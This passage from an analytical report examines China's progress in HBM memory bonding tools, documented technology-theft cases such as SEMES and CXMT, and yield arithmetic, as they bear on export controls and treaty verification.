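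China also has strong suppliers for the other steps in hybrid bonding. Hwatsing is a major supplier of polishing tools. Piotech, a toolmaker in Shenyang, makes machines that deposit thin films, including the insulating layers that hybrid bonding depends on. Chinese memory and logic factories use these machines widely. A state with neither industry would have a much harder time.

Foreign toolmakers are less far ahead of Chinese firms in hybrid bonding than their TC bonder sales suggest. Chinese firms do trail a leader in logic chips, where hybrid bonding is in volume production for AMD and Intel processors. But no memory maker uses it in volume for HBM, so every toolmaker is still at the trial stage there. Hanmi, despite its early start, plans to show only a prototype of its second-generation hybrid bonder in 2026.

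Chinese firms also have a strong motive to develop hybrid bonding. Hsiao (2026), in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, reports analysts' view that export controls have left denser stacking as one of the few ways for China to narrow the performance gap. A Chinese chipmaker without EUV scanners may want hybrid bonding before it becomes cheaper than solder, whereas a Korean memory maker can wait until then.

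### Piotech, Naura and the money behind them

Piotech has the longest public record among Chinese hybrid bonder makers. In September 2025 its bonding subsidiary, Piotech Jianke, announced plans to raise up to 1.04 billion yuan, including up to 450 million yuan (more than $60 million) from a vehicle of Big Fund III, the third phase of China's national chip investment fund. TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025) describes the investment as the fund's first publicly disclosed project, which suggests Beijing considers bonding a priority.

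The subsidiary had revenue of 1.15 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37 million yuan. That revenue is about a fortieth of the price that Hanmi's chairman gave for one hybrid bonder. But toolmakers often record revenue only when the customer accepts the machine, so the figure may leave out bonders that were on trial. The parent company may also have sold some bonders itself.

Later claims are much bolder. In September 2026 Piotech's chairman, Lü Guangquan, said that its hybrid bonding products were already in large-scale mass production, while some of its other bonding tools were still in customer trials, according to 财联社's *拓荆科技吕光泉：Hybrid Bonding相关产品已在大规模量产 推进三维IC装备中心建设* (2026). He didn't say how many machines customers were using or what they made with them. 莊 specifies in *HBM封裝技術轉向！三星、SK海力士同步決定：HBM4暫不導入混合鍵合* that Piotech's wafer-to-wafer bonding has reached mass production,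 and reports that revenue from the business grew by 42% in 2025. National Business Daily's *利好突袭！半导体“大牛股”发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Piotech's product range now includes die-to-wafer bonders too, but this doesn't show that anyone is using them to make HBM.

These reports make it likely that Piotech has at least one wafer-to-wafer machine in production use. They provide little evidence about HBM, because flash memory and image sensors are the more obvious uses for such a machine.

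Naura is the Chinese firm with the most relevant claim, because its Qomola HPD30, launched in March 2026, bonds single dies to wafers. Zhang's article in Chinese says that Naura's hybrid bonders, which include both die-to-wafer and wafer-to-wafer machines, passed customer trials and won batch orders in the first half of 2026. Yicai Global's *China's Naura to Buy Semiconductor Packaging Equipment Startup for USD61 Million* (2026), an English version by the same journalist, says the orders were for the HPD30. If the Chinese wording is closer to what Naura reported, some or all of the orders may be for wafer-to-wafer machines.

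Naura's claimed orders also came surprisingly quickly. Hwatsing needed about two years to get from first approvals to batch orders for thinning tools, whereas Naura claims to have had batch orders within about three months of the HPD30's launch. Customers may have been testing the machine long before the launch, as is common. Naura hasn't named them, and a batch could be only a few machines.

In October 2026, Naura agreed to buy the hybrid-bonder company Nuohe Jianwei for 405 million yuan. Nuohe Jianwei was founded only in April 2025, but according to 金融界's *北方华创拟4.05亿元收购诺合键维，加码混合键合设备布局* (2026), it bought equipment, intellectual property, an existing business and a research team. Counting from its founding date would therefore badly understate how long the technology took to develop.

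Naura says that Nuohe's machines align to nanometre precision and have won repeat orders, but also that they are still going through technical changes, customer trials and their first sales. Nuohe hasn't reached mass production, and it lost 29.9 million yuan in 2025 and 9.4 million in the first half of 2026. Naura is paying 94 million yuan (about $14 million) more than the 311 million yuan book value of Nuohe's net assets. That would be a modest premium if Nuohe had solved one of the hardest problems in packaging. The price is weak evidence that it hasn't, though, because the seller is a state-linked investment fund and Naura's chairman sits on the fund's investment committee.

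That same month, AMEC, a large Chinese maker of etching tools, also announced plans to invest up to 35 million yuan (about $5 million) in Qinghe Jingyuan, partly to develop and deliver hybrid bonders, Securities Daily reports. That is less than the price of one hybrid bonder. Dongxing Securities adds that Maxwell and Bio-Chem (百傲化学) have delivered hybrid bonders to customers for trials. So at least five Chinese groups are working on these machines, and a lack of money is unlikely to hold them back.

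None of these firms has published its bonders' placement accuracy on a customer's line, their hourly output in production or their yield for tall stacks. Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese foundry had demonstrated mass production of logic and memory joined by hybrid bonding. If a customer announced HBM made on a Chinese die-to-wafer bonder, with even a rough yield, that would be better evidence than all the investments so far.

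### Why taller stacks delay the need

Memory makers wanted hybrid bonding mainly to save height. Solder bumps take up space between the dies, so removing them leaves room for more layers or for thicker, sturdier dies. SK hynix calculates that dies in a twenty-layer stack could be up to 24% thicker without bumps, and that the stack's thermal resistance would be about 35% lower than with its present method.

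The height of a memory stack is limited because it sits beside a processor under the same cooling plate. Logic wafers are 775 micrometres thick, so a taller stack would stick up above the processor. JEDEC allowed 720 micrometres up to HBM3E and raised the limit to 775 for HBM4. The extra 55 micrometres let memory makers build sixteen layers with solder.

JEDEC is now discussing a limit of 900 or even 1,000 micrometres for later generations, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026). Simple division shows why this matters, if one ignores the base die:

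| Layers | Height limit | Space for each die and its joint |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 775 µm (HBM4) | 48 µm |
| 20 | 775 µm | 39 µm |
| 20 | 900 µm (under discussion) | 45 µm |
| 20 | 1,000 µm (under discussion) | 50 µm |

A twenty-layer stack 1,000 micrometres tall would have slightly more room per layer than today's sixteen-layer stacks, so solder might work for another generation. Processors are also getting thicker because chipmakers have begun to stack dies inside them, which leaves more room for tall memory beside them.

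Other reasons to adopt hybrid bonding soon are weakening. Samsung and SK hynix are developing structures that carry heat out of the stack without changing how they join the dies. Nvidia and other customers have shown limited interest in sixteen-layer memory, and industry sources expect twelve layers to remain the most common choice for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

The forecasts have moved accordingly. Samsung has planned limited commercial use with HBM4E, but SK hynix has ruled that generation out and now sees HBM5 as the earliest possibility. Counterpoint Research expects full-scale production of HBM with hybrid bonding around 2029 or 2030, as does Hanmi. Hanmi earns its money from TC bonders, so it benefits if customers expect a delay, but the others have no such incentive. Memory makers expected to need hybrid bonding for HBM4 and then found another way, and they might do so again.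 But SK hynix considers it essential at twenty layers or more, and the number of connections per stack keeps growing.

### What the delay does to hybrid bonders as a control point

Until about 2029, controlling hybrid bonders would do little to limit the supply of HBM, because every current generation uses solder. Even after that, a state without hybrid bonders could keep making HBM4 with TC bonders, so the lack would reduce the quality of its accelerators more than their number. Their memory would be slower or smaller than that of the best accelerators abroad, and the state might need more of them for the same work, but a treaty that limits total computing power has to count them too.

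The delay also gives Chinese toolmakers about three years to improve before the main HBM market opens. Foreign firms have the same three years and will gain experience from the use of their machines in logic factories. But a treaty depends on whether a Chinese machine can make usable stacks at all, not on whether Naura can outsell Besi. Three more years of funded work with customers make usable stacks more likely.

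Hybrid bonders would be few enough for inspectors to list every machine, even though sales forecasts differ widely. Yole Group expects the market to reach $397 million by 2030, Yicai Global reports, which is only around 55 machines a year at about $7 million each. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst projection of about €476 million for Besi alone. But many of the buyers listed would have nothing to do with HBM, because makers of ordinary processors, flash memory and image sensors also use hybrid bonding.

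Hybrid bonding could also let a state do without HBM. Chinese researchers have proposed joining DRAM directly to logic chips made with older technology, so that the memory sits on top of the processor instead of beside it. Such a chip would need neither an HBM stack nor the TC bonder that assembles one, so a treaty that tracked only TC bonders would not cover the machines that make it. Wafer-to-wafer bonders, which China seems closest to mastering, could make the chip if the dies on both wafers were the same size.

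## How much time do recruited engineers, stolen designs and dismantled machines save?

Recruited engineers probably save the most time and dismantled machines the least, with stolen drawings and software in between. Together they might take a year or two off the design of a bonder, but they would do much less to speed up customer trials or raise yield. The closest documented case is a South Korean firm started by a former researcher at SEMES, Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary. It built 14 copied cleaning machines within about three years of its founding.

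### What each route transfers

Engineers who dismantle a machine can see how its parts fit together, measure them, read the makers' names on the motors and encoders, and analyse the ceramic in the heater. But they can't see how the maker fired the ceramic or how much a part may vary before the machine stops working. If a shaft in the bond head measures 20.003 millimetres, its designer may have asked for 20 millimetres to within 0.005 or to within 0.05. Guessing too tight a tolerance wastes money, and guessing too loose a one may produce bonders that miss their targets.

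Drawings give the tolerances and usually the materials and surface finishes. They rarely include the reasons for these choices, so a copyist who has to replace a foreign part can't tell which of its features matter.

A bonder's software contains its control logic, such as when to switch from controlling force to controlling height. The owner of a machine can sometimes copy its program and run it on identical hardware. Adapting the program to a different motor or heater is much harder without the source code, the version that programmers write and edit. A cut-off state would have to replace some foreign parts, so it would need the source code or have to write its own software. It would also have to calibrate each new bonder, because the corrections stored in one machine don't fit another.

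Recruited engineers know why a design was chosen and which alternatives failed. Suppose a team wants to test each new heater for two million bonds before trusting it. At nearly 700,000 bonds a month, one test takes about three months, so testing five designs one after another would take 15 months. A recruit who remembers which design lasted would save the team 12 months, but it would still need three months to check that its own heaters are as good.

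Each engineer knows only part of the work, though. A designer from Hanmi may know how to mount a heater without knowing how to make one. A service engineer may know less about the design but a lot about how the machines fail after a year in a factory, and that knowledge could be more useful in the later stages.

### The copied cleaning tools

SEMES developed a machine that cleans wafers with carbon dioxide instead of water, which reduces defects in very fine circuits. Lim's *What Is the Core Technology of the 'Korea's First Developed' Semiconductor Equipment* calls it the first of its kind in the world. Prosecutors say a former SEMES researcher began misusing the company's cleaning technology in March 2018 and founded his own firm in 2019. He and other former employees allegedly got technical information and blueprints from SEMES's suppliers, or kept them when they left.

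The firm made 14 machines worth about 71 billion won (over $50 million) and exported them to Chinese companies and others, according to Asia Economy's *Prosecutors Indict 7 Executives of Domestic Company*. The machines averaged about 5 billion won each, roughly the price of a Hanmi TC bonder. The scheme ran from March 2018 to December 2021, and a Seoul court reportedly sentenced former SEMES employees to 18 months in prison, according to *Ex-Samsung employees sentenced to jail for leaking tech to China* (Matei, 2022).

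The exports allegedly continued after the founder's arrest in May 2022. Prosecutors say his brother took over the firm and sold a version of the machine with a modified exterior. When investigators seized equipment on its way to the port, the firm allegedly sent parts to China in eight shipments and had local factories assemble them. Prosecutors indicted the brother and six others in January 2024. If the allegations are true, Chinese factories could assemble the machine but still relied on parts from South Korea.

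This is good evidence that former insiders can copy a production tool quickly. But the firm was in South Korea, where it could approach SEMES's own suppliers, whereas a cut-off state would have to find or make many of those parts itself. A cleaning machine also doesn't have to place dies to within 2 micrometres. And it is unclear how well the copies worked in their buyers' factories.

A second case also involved SEMES's designs. In June 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld prison terms of 12 to 18 months for a vice president and three colleagues at a partner company of SK hynix, as Asia Economy's *Prison Sentence Finalized for Vice President of SK hynix Partner Company* reports. The company was fined 1 billion won. The charges covered a leak of SK hynix's cleaning recipes and transistor technology to a Chinese chipmaker around 2018. Prosecutors also accused the group of using SEMES schematics,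 obtained through former employees, to develop tools for export to China. It is unclear whether the group delivered a finished machine.

Chinese toolmakers have similar disputes with each other. Former employees of King Semi, a toolmaker in Shenyang, founded a rival in 2016. According to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *King Semi Settles Chinese Criminal Trade Secret Case for 60 Million RMB*, King Semi noticed suspicious machines while dealing with its customers and complained to the police in October 2020, so the rival had begun selling machines within about four years of its founding. The rival later settled for 60 million yuan (over $8 million). The SEMES and King Semi cases suggest that former insiders can start selling machines within three or four years of founding a company, at least when they can buy parts freely.

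### Disputes over bonders and bonding technology

There seems to be no public case of a Chinese firm building a TC bonder from stolen drawings. The closest dispute involves two South Korean companies. In 2021, an engineer who had worked in the Hanmi department that develops TC bonders moved to a firm that Asia Economy's *Hanmi Semiconductor's Final Victory in 'Unfair Competition Prohibition' Case* calls "H Corporation", generally understood to be Hanwha's toolmaking business. Hanmi sued the engineer and won in August 2023. An appeal court also barred the engineer from using or disclosing Hanmi's technical information, and Hanmi's victory became final in May 2024. The rulings don't establish that Hanwha used any of the information.

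Hanwha won orders for TC bonders from SK hynix by April 2025, about four years after the engineer's move. This is weak evidence of how much time one recruit saves, because Hanwha already made machines that place chips on circuit boards. Later in 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that Hanwha's bonders were still not in use.

The two companies are also fighting over patents. Tsai and Kuo's *Hanwha Semitech and Hanmi Semiconductor escalate HBM equipment patent dispute* reports that Hanmi sued Hanwha in December 2024 and that Hanwha countersued over technology that reportedly concerns bonders for HBM3E. DIGITIMES's *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents* reports that they were still arguing in a Seoul court in July 2026. These suits matter a great deal to SK hynix's suppliers but have little bearing on a treaty, because a state already breaking a treaty is unlikely to respect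 patents. Such a state could also read both companies' patents for free. Patents explain how an invention works but seldom give all the settings and tolerances needed to build it well.

Other leaks concern the processes around the bonder. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former SK hynix employee who had taken technical data to get a job at a Huawei subsidiary, according to *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, August 2026). When prosecutors charged him in 2025, South Korean newspapers said the data included hybrid bonding technology.

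Two months earlier, another appeal court had sentenced a researcher to two and a half years for leaking technology to a Chinese firm. Asia Economy's *Researchers Who Leaked Semiconductor Technology to China After Missing Promotion* describes the technology only as semiconductor-related, but South Korean investigators had earlier said that what seems to be the same case involved wafer polishing. Neither leak is known to have produced a working tool.

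A toolmaker can also benefit from its customers' secrets. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced a former TSMC employee who had moved to a subsidiary of the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron to ten years. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) reports the judge's view that he had used former colleagues to collect TSMC's secrets. Prosecutors had said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron's etching tools qualify for use at TSMC. A government that controls its memory makers could order them to share such information with a domestic toolmaker.

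### What Samsung's recipes did for CXMT

The best-documented leaks in the memory industry concern manufacturing recipes. They helped CXMT, which was founded in 2016 and is now China's largest DRAM maker. A researcher surnamed Jeon joined CXMT that year after 28 years at Samsung. Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026) reports that a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2026.

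The leaked recipe had more than 600 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. Prosecutors alleged that it reached CXMT as handwritten notes with details such as gas ratios (Tom's Hardware, *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*). TechSpot notes that company monitoring systems can catch someone copying files or photographing a screen more easily than someone taking notes by hand.

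Another former Samsung manager, surnamed Kim, was sentenced to seven years in prison in February 2025 over a leak of 18-nanometre DRAM technology. DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports that the court also convicted an employee of a partner company. An appeal court cut Kim's sentence to six years that July, partly because he had cooperated with prosecutors, according to Financial News' *Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced to 6 Years in Second Trial* (2025).

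In what seems to be the same case, the Supreme Court ordered a retrial in early 2026. It ruled that passing secrets among accomplices is a separate crime from using them, as Asia Economy's *Gang That Leaked Core Semiconductor Technology to China* explains. The secrets allegedly included equipment designs as well as process data, according to ChannelNews' *Supreme Court Raises Criminal Stakes in Samsung Chip Tech Leak Case*.

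*Top China memory firm wanted to use stolen Samsung secrets* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that Samsung had spent five years developing its 18-nanometre process. In 2023, CXMT began mass-producing what TechSpot calls China's first 10-nanometre-class DRAM, a label that covers 18 nanometres. Prosecutors say this is "difficult to explain" without Samsung's data. They may be right, but CXMT still took seven years from its founding to reach mass production, longer than Samsung had needed to develop the process.

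The comparison is unfair to CXMT, because Samsung already had decades of experience and working factories. According to TechSpot, Jeon testified in August 2026 that CXMT at first lacked even basic laboratory facilities and that its managers had planned from the start to use Samsung's recipe. He had been convicted and may have wanted to shift some of the blame to his former employer. If he was right, the recipe spared CXMT much of the research, but the company still had to build a factory and get hundreds of steps to work on its own machines.

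CXMT also got technology legally from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's leaders once claimed to have about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) argues that Qimonda's engineers were a more lasting gain than the documents. One of them, Karl-Heinz Kuesters, had worked for Qimonda and its parent companies for 24 years. He could tell CXMT which of Qimonda's design choices to keep and how to get a memory cell from the laboratory into volume production.

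Even with the documents and the recruits, CXMT was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, Wang and colleagues estimate. The company made its first annual profit only that year and still had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan (over $5 billion). HBM output is a better measure of its technical progress than the profit, which came largely from a jump in DRAM prices.

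### China's EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* that China had secretly built a prototype EUV scanner in Shenzhen. The article relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project. They said former ASML engineers had built the scanner by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and that this would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. China's wider recruitment drive, which began in 2019, offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000).

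A separate team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components from lithography machines. A camera films each desk, and workers earn a bonus when they successfully reassemble a component. The project also salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer.

The prototype was complete in early 2025 and fills nearly a whole factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters published its account. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

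ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. If China went from prototype to chips in five years, it would take 13 years less than ASML did, but the five-year figure is only a forecast so far. Some of the saving would also come from knowing that EUV works, which requires no theft, as Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters.

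The later evidence is mixed. In July 2026 the prototype was still years from production, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. In October a Huawei executive confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype light source that it hopes to commercialise in three to five years. Experts doubted that China could develop a viable EUV scanner within a decade, according to Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026).

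One of those experts, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said he had not yet heard of an earlier Chinese lithography machine being used in mass production. But Potkin had already reported, from one unnamed source, that a state-owned company was producing deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the generation before EUV. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, though the machines still needed testing. So sceptics may be underrating China's progress, even if they are right about EUV.

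The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because China has struggled to obtain mirrors like Zeiss's. ASML's former engineers could explain how to use such mirrors but had never made them. A state that recruited Hanmi's engineers could have the same problem with heaters if Hanmi buys them from a specialist. The delay would be much shorter, because fast heaters are far easier to make than EUV mirrors.

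### Khan's centrifuges and Soviet chips

Two older cases show how much the results of copying can vary. The first is Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, which used gas centrifuges. These spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope needed for reactors and bombs. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium this way. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts. Pakistan first enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978 and was producing weapons-grade material by the early 1980s.

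The Soviet Union copied Western chips for decades and never caught up. Its agents and front companies obtained designs, finished chips and manufacturing equipment. Soviet factories had a copy of Intel's 1974 processor, the 8080, by about the end of the 1970s, and a copy of its 1978 successor, the 8086, by the mid-1980s. But Intel introduced the much more powerful 386 in 1985, and the Soviet industry was still years behind when the country broke up in 1991.

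Khan had a fixed target, because Pakistan could make a bomb with centrifuges that a European company would have considered obsolete. A copied processor lost much of its value once a better one existed. Khan also bought special steel, valves and electrical equipment from European suppliers, who often sold them openly, while the Soviet Union faced export controls and struggled to make enough pure chemicals and reliable machines at home.

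Centrifuge plants also tolerate failure better than chip production does. A plant with a tenth of its centrifuges out of service can still enrich uranium, though more slowly. A chip has to survive every step of its manufacture. If a process has 500 steps and each ruins 1% of the chips that reach it, fewer than 1% of the chips survive. Reducing the loss at each step to 0.1% raises the share that survive to about 61%.

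Like Pakistan, a state that needed bonders to escape a treaty would have a fixed target, since today's HBM would be good enough. Bonders also work independently, so a factory could keep running while some were being repaired. But a state that was truly cut off couldn't buy parts as freely as Khan did, and if it had no good DRAM industry, it would have the same problem making the dies that the Soviets had.

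### The leaks nobody detects

Known cases may exaggerate how often theft succeeds, because a stolen design is easier to notice once it has become a machine on sale. King Semi discovered its rival this way.

In a hypothetical set of ten thefts, four lead to working machines. If investigators detect half of the successful thefts and a tenth of the failed ones, they will find on average 2 successes and 0.6 failures. About 77% of the known cases would then be successes, although the true rate is 40%.

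The opposite bias is also possible, because a well-run state programme might hide its successes better than a private firm that has to find customers. The Shenzhen project gave some recruits false names and had been running for years before Reuters reported on it. So the lack of a known case involving stolen TC bonder designs is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen them. Legal recruitment is even harder to count, because an engineer who changes jobs without taking documents may never appear in court.

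### Which stages get shorter

The table gives a rough judgement of how much these routes would help at each stage.

| Stage | Likely time saved | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Perhaps one or two years | Drawings reduce guesswork, and recruits know which designs failed |
| Qualification | A few months | Recruits can prepare for the trials, but the customer still has to run them |
| Building a fleet | A few months, more with the original suppliers | The state still has to make or buy parts for every machine |
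| Production at good yield | Little | The right settings depend on the factory's own dies and materials |

The prototype estimate is consistent with the SEMES case, but no known case allows a direct comparison between a bonder team with stolen designs and one without. The qualification estimate is also uncertain. Stolen drawings might have prevented some faults in the two years between Hwatsing's first approvals and its batch orders, but customers would still have wanted to see the machines run for months.

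China would gain less from stolen designs than a state starting from nothing would, because it already has at least one TC bonder that can make samples. Its toolmakers would probably learn more from people who have kept bonders running in an HBM factory, such as Hanmi's service engineers or SK hynix's process engineers. These recruits could help find faults faster during customer trials and early production, where Chinese firms have the least experience.

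## Why does a working tool not yet mean working production?

A state with good bonders and grinders would still have to learn to make HBM with them, which can take years. Samsung could buy any tool it wanted, but it still needed about two years to get its HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, through Nvidia's tests. CXMT was ordering American and Japanese equipment for HBM in 2024, according to *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware). Downing (2026) reports in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume more than two years later.

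### What the factory has to learn

The factory first has to find a recipe, the temperatures, forces and timings that the bonder follows for each die. If the solder is too cool it doesn't melt properly, and if it stays hot too long the joint can turn brittle. A recipe copied from SK hynix would only be a starting point, since the factory's own dies and materials would differ.

Testing recipes takes many stacks. To be reasonably sure that a rise in the success rate from 98% to 99% per bond wasn't luck, engineers would need about 1,200 bonds made with the old recipe and as many with the new one. A bonder can make those in little more than an hour, but some weak joints fail only after long use. A common reliability test runs for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, so a team that waits for each result before trying the next recipe can try at most eight recipes a year.

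Materials cause similar delays. A die has thousands of solder bumps, and one that is too short may never touch the pad below it. A cut-off state might have to replace the solder, the cleaning chemicals and the material that fills the gaps between the bumps, and each replacement could mean adjusting the bonding recipe again.

Thin dies also warp, because copper and resin shrink more than silicon as they cool. Wang and colleagues list warping, cracking, heat stress and bonding defects among CXMT's problems, and expect them to get worse as CXMT moves from eight dies per stack to twelve. Even the leading memory makers have trouble with cracking and heat in twelve-die HBM4.

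Cleaning and inspection take practice too. Flux, the chemical that removes oxide from solder, can leave residue in gaps only a few micrometres high. X-ray and ultrasound images can show voids, but engineers must first learn which marks matter.

Then the factory has to make all its bonders perform equally well. Suppose ten bonders build twelve-die stacks, nine with a success rate of 99% per bond and one with 95%. The bad machine would ruin nearly half its stacks, but the factory's overall yield would fall only from 89% to 85%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. To find the faulty machine, engineers need a record of which bonder placed each die.

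### Film or moulding compound?

How much the bonder has to do depends on whether the factory puts film between the dies, as Samsung and Micron do, or uses mass reflow and a moulding compound, as SK hynix does.

With film, the bonder finishes each joint before it places the next die. It has to melt the solder, soften the film, and press hard enough to squeeze the film out from between the bumps. Uneven pressure can trap some film in the joint. Bonding each new die also heats the layers below, so the lowest joint in a twelve-die stack is heated twelve times. But the film holds every die flat as the stack grows.

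With mass reflow, the bonder only tacks each die in place, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 CXMT, 韓 HBM3 추격 나서...내년 'MR-MUF' 방식 양산* (2025). An oven then melts all the solder in the stack at once, and a liquid moulding compound flows into the gaps. The bonder spends less time on each die, and its accuracy matters a little less because molten solder's surface tension tends to pull a slightly misplaced die towards its target. But the tacks may not hold a warped die flat in the oven, and the compound can trap air as it flows. The factory therefore needs a very good compound. South Korean newspapers have reported that SK hynix gets its compound from the Japanese firm Namics.

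A state with mediocre bonders would probably prefer mass reflow. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that CXMT worked on both methods and chose mass reflow for HBM3, though Wang and colleagues regard the choice as unconfirmed. ZDNet Korea attributes the choice to the method's advantages in tall stacks and SK hynix's success with it, so the choice isn't evidence that CXMT's bonders are poor.

### How small losses add up

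A stack fails if any one of its bonds fails. If each bond succeeds with the same probability and failures are independent, the share of good twelve-die stacks is that probability multiplied by itself twelve times:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

The factory with 99% success per bond uses about 13.5 dies for each good stack, and the one with 95% uses about 22, or 1.6 times as many. A process with a slightly lower success rate per bond can therefore waste many more dies on a tall stack.

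The calculation assumes that every die was good before bonding, but tests miss some faults, and thinning and cutting can damage dies that passed. If 1% of the dies are bad, the first factory's yield falls from 89% to about 79%.

Repairs can raise the yield above what the formula predicts, because spare cells and connections can save some faulty stacks. Failures also tend to cluster. If a faulty heater makes all its bad bonds in the same few stacks, the other stacks survive, and the yield is again higher than predicted.

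Reported yields are hard to compare because companies may count different steps. A weak source, ProHoster's *SK hynix удалось свести брак при выпуске HBM3E до скромных 20 %*, puts the historical yield for HBM at 40–60% and SK hynix's 2024 yield for HBM3E at about 80%. Two unnamed people put SK hynix's yield at about 70% in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Both SK hynix figures are far above any reported for CXMT.

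### Samsung's long wait for Nvidia

Even an established memory maker can need more than a year to get a new product through a customer's tests. Samsung announced a twelve-die HBM3E in February 2024. That May, Reuters reported that Samsung had been trying since 2023 to get its HBM3 and HBM3E through Nvidia's tests, and had failed because the chips ran too hot and used too much power. Samsung denied that heat and power were the problem. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Samsung needed a new design. The twelve-die version passed in September 2025, about 19 months after the announcement, according to South Korean press reports.

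Reports gave several causes for Samsung's difficulties with HBM. In March 2024, analysts told Reuters that Samsung's HBM3 yield was 10–20%, compared with 60–70% at SK hynix, and some blamed its use of film. Samsung defended the film. The South Korean press later reported that the company had redesigned the DRAM die itself. Wang notes that Samsung had also dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because the market looked too small. SK hynix, by contrast, had been developing HBM since 2013.

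None of these reports cited a shortage of tools as a cause. But the case is less relevant to a state that only needs usable memory, because Nvidia's standards were unusually strict and Samsung was selling HBM3E to other customers in the meantime. Samsung also recovered, and by the second quarter of 2026 it had 33% of the world's HBM revenue, according to Counterpoint Research.

### CXMT's moving target

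CXMT started developing HBM in 2023, made a four-die HBM2 the next year, and planned an eight-die HBM3 for 2026 and a twelve-die HBM3E for 2027, according to 조's *중국 CXMT 맹추격, 올해 HBM3·내년 HBM3E 양산 목표*. The HBM3 plan slipped. In November 2025 CXMT had samples and aimed to start volume production in the first half of 2026, but an executive at the research firm TechInsights doubted that its yield would reach 40% by then and expected substantial volume only at the end of 2026. ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reports that by April 2026 CXMT was still ordering materials in sample quantities.

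CXMT may have decided to skip HBM3. By September 2026 it had reportedly begun making HBM3E in risk production, an early run made before the process is fully qualified. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. In October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months, with a yield of only 20–30%. One of them said the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

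Estimates of CXMT's lag behind the leaders have fallen. Wang put it at six to eight years in December 2024. By September 2026, people familiar with the company put it at three to five years, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*, and a South Korean industry association said about three, according to *Китай догоняет гигантов памяти NAND и DRAM без EUV-литографии* (2026). The association may have wanted to alarm its own government. Also, a three-year lag in launching a product doesn't mean CXMT will reach SK hynix's yield in three years.

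### Huawei's unnamed supplier

Huawei already ships accelerators with what it calls its own HBM. *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) lists 128 gigabytes of memory called HiBL 1.0 in the Ascend 950PR and 144 gigabytes of the faster HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT. Downing reports that Huawei doesn't say who makes either, so it is unclear how much of the work is Chinese. Some of the memory could come from stockpiled foreign chips. If a Chinese factory is making all of it, the country can do more than CXMT's record suggests.

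China has a few possible HBM suppliers. In 2024 Huawei was leading a state-backed group that included the DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua and aimed to mass-produce HBM2 by 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs HBM memory manufacturing in China*. XMC has a separate HBM project. There seems to be no public evidence that either has reached volume production.

Huawei will present a more ambitious design at a conference in February 2027. It has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, and joins five whole wafers by hybrid bonding. unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026) describes it as a research design with no production date or published yield. If 70% of the dies on each of the five wafers worked, only 17% of the stacks would have no bad dies before repairs. According to UA.News' *Huawei plans to unveil AI memory with a 4,096-bit interface*, it is unknown whether Huawei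 can make the design economically.

### How much of CXMT's delay comes from bonding?

Bonding probably accounts for less of the delay than the DRAM dies and the vertical connections through them. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-die HBM3 with a yield of about 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking and packaging, or roughly 25% overall. They suggest that a mature DRAM process of this generation yields 85–90%. The table shows what CXMT would gain by fixing each part separately:

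| | Dies | Stacking and packaging | Overall | Good stacks per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
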